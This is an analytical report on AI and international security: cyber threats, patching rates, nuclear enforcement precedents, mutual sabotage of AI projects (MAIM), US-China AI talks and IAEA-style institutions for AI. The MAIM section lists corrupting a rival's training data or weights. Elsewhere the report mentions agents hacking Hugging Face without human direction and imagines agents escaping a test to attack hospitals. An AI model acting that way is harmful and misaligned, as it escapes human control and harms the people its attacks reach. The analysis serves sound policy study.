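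The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most common of these tools. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, it also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

The FBI and NCSC warnings are compatible. An old weakness in a power company is still dangerous, and automation makes it practical for attackers to check every power company in a country for it. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten password or key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which AI can now find in minutes. The NCSC also expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

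The autumn attacks therefore provide little evidence about models like Mythos. They show what happens when ordinary skills become easy to obtain, which is the second of Lohn's four levels rather than the third. The figures also include only attacks that somebody noticed. An intruder who used an unknown flaw and stayed quiet might not appear in them for a year or more. In December the NCSC published a post about newer models, headed *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

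### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until a developer writes a fix, known as a patch, and users install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than writing and installing patches.

Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source projects by 22 May, and the projects had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. The company's public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, covers flaws of every severity and listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 fixes.

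Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why this matters. Suppose that defenders fix only a share, f, of the flaws they find, and that attackers can use the rest. If each side finds x of the N flaws, the attacker can expect to have

x × (1 − f × x ÷ N)

that still work. The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix half | Usable if they fix 14 per cent |
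|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

Better search tools eventually favour defence only if defenders fix more than half of the vulnerabilities they find. If they fix less than half, better searching on both sides always helps the attacker.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were recent, and developers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the count may be too low. The volunteers who maintain many of these projects were also overloaded, partly by many worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

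Later figures suggest that the recent dates explain only part of the problem. About five months after the project began, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 recorded fixes. By then, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if every recorded fix was for one of those flaws, only about 13 per cent of them had been recorded as fixed. Unannounced fixes would raise the share, but there would have to be about three for every recorded fix to bring it above half.

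Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it do much better. Businesses used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 in a month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The same tools produce very different results in different organisations, as we would expect from Slayton's argument. Money explains part of the difference. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants can use the credits to write fixes as well as find flaws, but a volunteer still has to review each fix.

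### Old equipment and slow updates

Lohn notes that writing a patch has usually taken less time than getting people to install it. The WannaCry attack, for example, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Users sometimes have good reason to delay, because an update may require a restart, interfere with other software or contain a mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights.

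Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers. AI helps them exploit that flaw faster, so a delay in updating is more dangerous than before. Lohn therefore expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates quickly than by writing them quickly.

Industrial systems are the hardest to update. A factory or water company may run a controller for 20 years or more, sometimes after its maker has stopped issuing patches, and may be able to install updates only during a shutdown. Some flaws are in the hardware, and a software patch for them may slow the machine or be impossible. Small organisations with few security staff run much of this infrastructure. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026, Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and the agency partly blames years of buying "tech on the cheap".

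### The short run and the long run

In the short run, AI probably favours attackers. They can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to fix it and persuade everyone to update. Anthropic, which sells models to defenders, also describes the present as a risky interim period, but expects software to be much safer afterwards.

That better future depends on how many new flaws developers create. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws, its developers add 100 a month and AI lets its security team fix 150 a month. The flaws will be gone in 20 months. But if AI also lets the developers write twice as much code of the same quality, they will add 200 flaws a month, and the total will grow by 50 a month. AI already writes a great deal of software, so defenders need it to write better code as well as more. The most valuable use of a bug-finding model may be to check a program before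 release, because users then don't have to install a fix to benefit.

The long run will also come sooner for some targets than for others. A browser that updates itself overnight may soon have few flaws left that AI can find, while an old industrial controller could stay vulnerable for decades. Denying AI to attackers therefore helps some defenders more than others. Open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by six or seven months, which is long enough for Mozilla to find hundreds of flaws, fix them and update most of its users. That lead helps very little if a water company cannot replace its equipment until the 2030s. The company would gain more from measures that work without patches, such as disconnecting the controllers from the internet and keeping manual controls that its staff know how to use.

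## Enforcement and restraint between rival states

Keeping AI from attackers gives defenders some extra months. It does not stop a government that already has the technology, or one that builds something it promised not to build. Other states would have to make that government stop or give it reasons to hold back.

### How governments enforce the nuclear rules

The NPT sets no penalties, so enforcement begins with the IAEA's statute. Inspectors who find a violation report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If a majority agrees that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the Board tells the state to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its technical help, but only the Council can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions.

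A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The Council therefore cannot punish any of them, and it seldom punishes a state that one of them protects.

The procedure works smoothly when the accused government wants to settle. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and the Board reported Libya's violations to the Council for information only.

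Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which only asked it to reconsider. The Clinton administration considered bombing the country's reactor, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. In 1994 the United States instead promised fuel oil and two civilian reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production.

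That deal broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 on one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993. The Council did not impose nuclear sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first test. The Council later banned most of the country's exports. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Perry World House finds that North Korea still shows no interest in slowing its work on ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

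Enforcement against Iran went much further. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the sanctions that followed helped to produce the 2015 deal limiting Iran's enrichment. Under the deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could help restore sanctions but not block them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually abandoned the deal's limits.

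On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The bombing wrecked much of the equipment that could have enriched the uranium further, but Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the material was. Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. A wider war followed in 2026. Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far.

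A military strike can destroy a nuclear site that inspectors have found, but it may also end the inspections. Governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, but not in North Korea, which has them.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can both veto action by the UN Security Council. If either broke an agreement on AI, the Council could do nothing, and the other would have to enforce the agreement itself.

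### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one might destroy everybody. Rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence. If all governments knew this, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

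The sabotage would start quietly and become more violent if the rival carried on:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre, for example by disabling its cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or drones strike the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

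These steps give the rival several chances to stop before anyone is killed. For the threat to work, each side must be able to detect a dangerous project and must know which activities would provoke an attack. The projects must also remain vulnerable, and both governments must be able to keep a limited attack from turning into a war.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are already vulnerable to attack. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, security at most AI companies is lax, and an attack on the chip supply chain could cut off the best hardware for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this vulnerability, build data centres far from cities, discuss their red lines, and arrange inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

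### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. MAIM differs from it in several ways.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response? | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When does the response come? | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
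| How does a state know? | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies or inspectors have to judge a project's progress |
| Is the damage certain? | Almost: enough weapons survive to devastate the attacker | No: the project may recover |
| What has to stay safe or exposed? | Weapons stay safe, cities stay exposed | AI projects stay exposed |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney use differences like these to argue that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was only a teaching aid. They argue that a state that sabotages a project in advance does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, or even to be identified, because the risk of sabotage discourages a rival whoever is responsible. They also want less from MAIM than nuclear deterrence has achieved, since it would only have to prevent a dangerous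 race for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

Their reply settles some objections, but not the doubts about whether a state would know when to attack or whether an attack would work.

### Red lines and false alarms

AI improves gradually, so it may never be obvious that a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks suggests a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this red line leaves almost no time to react, and that AI will take over the research gradually, with no step that clearly crosses it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see possible early stages of this shift in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do.

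Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that red lines do not need to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because both sides would at least recognise a national blackout when it happened.

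Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that detection is harder still. Satellites and spies can track data centre construction, but a new algorithm may matter more than another data centre. The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms, surprised senior American officials. A dozen or more companies may be developing frontier AI at many sites. A spy who gets close enough to monitor a project can also steal its methods, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft.

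Mistakes could be disastrous in either direction. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might see a rival buying chips for a national cloud computing service and attack that. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid. Spies would detect 90 per cent of real bids, but they would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

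0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 per cent.

A government might attack anyway. If p is the chance that the bid is real, s is the chance that sabotage would stop it, L is the loss from being dominated and C is the cost of attacking, an attack makes sense when

p × s × L > C.

Suppose that being dominated by a rival would be ten times as bad for a government as the consequences of attacking, and that sabotage works half the time. The government would then have reason to attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival would otherwise achieve domination. It would attack on a 27 per cent chance, even though the alarm was probably false.

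Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and MAIM would reduce the danger because states would talk and allow inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

### Whether the threat would deter

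Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can restore an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects, but he has not yet seen it stop one.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well try. If G is the value of getting superintelligence first and K is the cost of the project, racing is worthwhile when

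(1 − s) × G > K.

Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, a government will race if it thinks success is worth more than ten times the cost of the project. A government that expects success to bring world dominance probably does think so. To deter it, the rival has to threaten a punishment beyond the loss of the project, which means moving towards the top of the escalation ladder.

More effective sabotage would discourage racing but make false alarms more dangerous. If the chance that sabotage succeeds rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the minimum prize that makes racing worthwhile rises from two to ten times the cost of the project. But the certainty a government needs before it attacks falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

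Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose slower methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know what it intended.

A state may also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

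The historical record offers little support for MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and of the Iranian and North Korean programmes since, though North Korea still built its arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's programme, but the bombing left inspectors unable to account for a stock of uranium large enough for ten bombs.

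Other researchers propose making AI projects harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that rivals would panic if they could neither see into such projects nor stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), similarly warn that if projects became immune to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

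Vulnerable projects would also undermine nonproliferation, because security weak enough for a rival's hackers to corrupt a model may also let them or a criminal gang copy it. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that rivals will spy on and interfere with each other's projects than as a plan for peace. Abecassis's alternative is more practical. He would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which rivals can see. States would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

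### Rules of conduct in cyberspace

States have had more success agreeing on how to behave than on threats or limits. In July 2015, a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary peacetime norms. Under these norms, a state should not, among other things, damage another's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams or knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks. That December, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the norms.

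In 2018 the talks divided into two groups, one backed by Washington and the other by Moscow, but the members later returned to a single process. In July 2025 they agreed to make it permanent. The new body, the Global Mechanism, was to start in 2026, meet every year and review its work every five years. It decides by consensus and has no inspectors. The process has also produced a directory of officials whom governments can call during a cyber incident, and more than 100 states have joined the directory.

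The norms have not stopped attacks that a government badly wanted to make. In the same month as the General Assembly's resolution, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. NotPetya and the attack on Ukraine's satellite modems followed. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied this. Even if the report is right, the hackers may not have broken the norm on infrastructure, because they did not damage anything.

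### The pledge on commercial espionage

A narrower agreement had more effect, at least for a time. In September 2015, President Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Shortly before Xi's visit, US officials had signaled that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that benefited from stolen secrets.

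The security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and found that the number of networks under active attack fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than five in May 2016. Most of the fall came before the pledge. It began in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Some hackers may also have become better at avoiding detection. The pledge probably reinforced a decline that other pressures had started.

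The agreement between the United States and China did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, an NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond its limits, though he thought there were fewer attacks than before. A month later US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing data from companies in at least a dozen countries, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two governments were fighting a trade war, so Beijing had less reason to worry that breaking the agreement would damage relations.

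Distillation makes the 2015 pledge harder to apply. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. The pledge forbids governments from knowingly supporting theft, but it does not clearly require them to stop a company that collects a model's answers through ordinary accounts.

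The UN norms and the 2015 pledge limit what states do with their hackers, but not how many hackers they employ or which exploits they keep. The NPT restricts possession itself, so a non-nuclear-weapon state breaks it by building a bomb even if it never uses one. A similar limit on cyber weapons would be much harder to verify because cyber arsenals are secret, and no major power would give up spying. One of the eleven norms asks states to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but it does not limit the tools states hold themselves.

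### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have so far discussed AI risks and behaviour rather than limits on models or chips. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lim and Kok report that when President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally establish one.

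In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without human direction. In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The group thought Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

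On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed to this in Washington later that week and established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House using Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and China's State Council using "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders separately agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, though China's statement gave few details.

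According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This would happen at their next exchange, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Five days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department announced its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies.

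In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The commitment goes beyond the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it is harder to define. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision but has little control over it. An outsider who inspected the weapon could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision.

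Even the narrower promise on nuclear weapons may not hold everywhere. Rendall and colleagues recall the Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, and think automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### What confidence-building measures can do

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges that the September agreements are not arms control. They do not slow AI development, change the balance of AI power, or include verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make their actions clearer, so that they are less likely to fight by accident. Lawfare notes that governments have turned to such measures partly because treaties have become hard to conclude. In the United States, these measures do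 not need approval from Congress.

The Cold War record is encouraging, within limits. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the next year and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when President Johnson explained to Moscow why American aircraft were moving in the Mediterranean.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other. Among other things, the agreement barred crews from pointing guns at the other side's ships or making mock attacks on them. By a common count, serious incidents at sea fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. The agreement didn't require either navy to give up ships, and both gained from avoiding collisions.

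Such measures sometimes led to stronger ones. In 1975 European and North American governments, including both superpowers, agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance. In 1986 they agreed to announce smaller exercises too, and to accept inspections that the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had never before allowed such inspections on its territory, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required many more. But it took 23 years to get from a hotline to inspections. The measures also failed to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in 1983, when a NATO command exercise called Able Archer led some Soviet commanders to prepare nuclear forces for a possible attack.

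An AI incident channel could help in a similar way. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospitals, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack and offer to help stop it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government behind a deliberate attack would give the same explanation. The channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand on which incidents to report and what evidence to share. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote, recommends agreed ways to classify incidents, named contacts and emergency procedures.

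A crisis hotline only helps if the other side answers. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Soviet Union and the United States treated their hotline as a tool for crises, while China has sometimes refused to talk to show displeasure.

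The speed of AI progress is less of an obstacle to these measures than to a treaty on frontier models. Perry World House argues that the relevant speed is how fast armed forces adopt AI, which is much slower than how fast companies improve it. Companies also publish many of their testing methods, so governments could cite these methods in an agreement without revealing military secrets.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok also interviewed, notes that the channel in the September arrangement does not include the companies. This may be the arrangement's largest gap. A navy knows when one of its ships has hit another, but a government may learn about an AI incident only when the developer reports it. Until developers have to tell their own governments promptly, officials on either side may have no information to share through the channel.

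## Institutions that might control the spread of advanced AI

Joining an institution that decided who may build or use advanced AI would require states to give up far more than hotlines and notifications do, so they would need something in return. The Baruch Plan of 1946, the first plan to control nuclear weapons, failed largely because it offered too little to the Soviet Union, the state whose consent mattered most.

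### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control the world's uranium and every plant that could be used to make a bomb, and its inspectors would look for hidden plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the few it had.

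The main problem was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union, which had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, would have had to stop and open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. Even after the Americans gave these up, their engineers would have known how to make more. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs and then work out the controls, but neither government would go first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

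Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who also blame growing Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. But they see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare opening, when powerful people took seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Anyone who wants a strong AI institution may have to draft a plan before such an opening, because the opening may not last long enough to design one from scratch.

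### Why the 1968 bargain worked

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961, but little happened until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed. By the mid-1960s each could destroy the other, so neither hoped to keep a monopoly, and both wanted to stop other countries, above all West Germany, from getting nuclear weapons. The United States dropped a plan to share a nuclear force with its allies, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty.

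Other states then bargained over the text. They obtained a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament and regular conferences to review both. Many also had an ally's protection, which the treaty did not mention. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped South Korea from buying a plutonium plant from France by making clear that the purchase would put American reactor loans, and the alliance itself, at risk.

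Like the Baruch Plan, the NPT was unequal, but it let the superpowers keep their arsenals and gave most other states more than they lost. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

### What an AI bargain could offer

Most states value the IAEA more for its help than for its inspections. That help ranges from radiotherapy to power plants. "They're in it for the carrots," Carl Robichaud said in CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested that members of an AI regime could get easier access to very capable models for peaceful work.

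Robichaud was not convinced, because companies already seemed willing to sell AI to everyone. That objection has weakened since April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from ordinary customers, because money alone no longer buys access to every model. But by most estimates, open-weight models catch up within three to seven months, so early access gives members only a few months' advantage over states that refuse to join. Each new model renews that advantage, as long as the leading companies stay ahead.

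Access to a model is also easy to withdraw, which would help enforce an agreement but makes the offer less attractive. Governments would be warier of relying on an American model for their defences after the order of June 2026, which barred all foreigners from two models overnight.

Countries that buy nuclear fuel had a similar worry about losing their supply. In 2019 the IAEA stocked a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which members in good standing can buy from if politics interrupts their normal supply. An AI agency could likewise hold a copy of a leading model's weights and enough chips to run it for members that lose access in this way. The agency would need very good security, since thieves could try to steal its copy too.

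Chips are a longer-lasting incentive because a country needs new ones every few years to keep up. Defensive tools may be easier to share. For example, a patch for a common browser protects everyone who installs it, including non-members. Sharing the method that found the flaw is harder. Hatz cites Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires more trust because explaining it can expose secrets.

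Poorer countries may care more about a share of the gains from AI. In November 2026, a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could fund these pools unconditionally, but to support nonproliferation they would have to put conditions on access, and some of the countries that most need the chips would lose them.

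### Middle powers and Mythos

Middle powers such as Germany, Canada and Japan have wealth and influence but no company at the very front of AI. The launch of Mythos showed them what a regime run by others might look like. Soon afterwards, foxphilip noted in the blog post *5 Takes on Mythos* that about 50 organisations had early access and that, as far as he knew, none was a company or government from a middle power. This was not quite right, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, though testing a model is different from using it to secure a country's hospitals.

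Middle powers benefited from many of the fixes, since a German Firefox user got the same update as an American one. But those with access had little reason to scan software that only Germany uses, such as its tax office systems.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the group small, because each new user is another possible source of leaks. But having one company draw up the list created a legitimacy problem, because the excluded governments had no rules to cite and nobody to appeal to. Under the NPT, by contrast, a state that accepts inspections can at least claim a right to civilian technology, even if suppliers do not always honour it.

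The blogger wants middle powers to negotiate for access with "hard leverage". They have some leverage because advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and South Korean memory, and few companies would give up the European market. These countries have mostly used it separately or on Washington's behalf.

### An agency like the IAEA

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives one of the fuller accounts of how an AI agency might work. Members would require their developers to meet common safety standards for the largest training runs. The agency would write the standards, monitor the developers and help members use AI for peaceful purposes.

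An international AI institution would start modestly, with national testing institutes comparing methods and their best practices becoming the first standards. Staff would then check whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Inspectors would enter data centres only years later. The IAEA grew in much the same way. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it.

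Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's anger over chip controls and fears of espionage. The agency would be easier to found without China but much less useful, because the United States wants to know what Chinese laboratories are doing and the agency could not enter them.

Before the NPT, the IAEA could inspect only the plants that a government had agreed to open, often because the seller of a reactor insisted on inspections. An AI agency without a treaty would have the same limit, and countries that stayed out would face no consequences. Belfield therefore proposes a treaty to accompany the agency.

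### Chips for members only

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict exports of AI chips the way Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that later met the standards could buy chips again.

A few countries could found such an institution, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production. Belfield counts one to three companies at many of these steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. A chip registry could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If China joined, Taiwan would need special treatment because Beijing does not accept it as a state. The IAEA provides a precedent, since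 it inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement with the United States even though Taiwan is not a member.

Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they quickly become outdated. An excluded country would therefore fall behind, but its old chips could still make it dangerous. Suppose an excluded country has 100,000 chips and a member has a million, and that the member triples its stock each year while the excluded country gets no more. In two years, the excluded country's stock falls from 10 per cent of the member's to about 1 per cent. But if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the old chips will then do what 900,000 could do at the start.

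Whether a state joins depends on what else it can get. Let A be the value to it of the members' chips, C the cost of accepting oversight and r the share of that value it could obtain from smugglers or other makers. Joining pays when

(1 − r) × A > C.

If a state values the chips at five times the burden of oversight, it joins unless it can replace more than 80 per cent of their value. Most countries can replace little of it. China can replace a growing share as Huawei expands, and oversight would be a heavy burden for it because inspectors from rival countries would see its laboratories.

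The United States has also agreed to consider allowing H200 chip sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Access to chips is the main incentive for China to accept inspectors, and it has less reason to accept them if it can buy chips this way.

O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal has a similar design but a more generous bargain. As Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely and deny non-members the essential inputs. The main political objection, which Hatz attributes to Emery-Xu and colleagues, is that a club of technologically advanced states may deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has. Belfield himself expects complaints from buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they do not regulate AI as the members want.

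### A pause button

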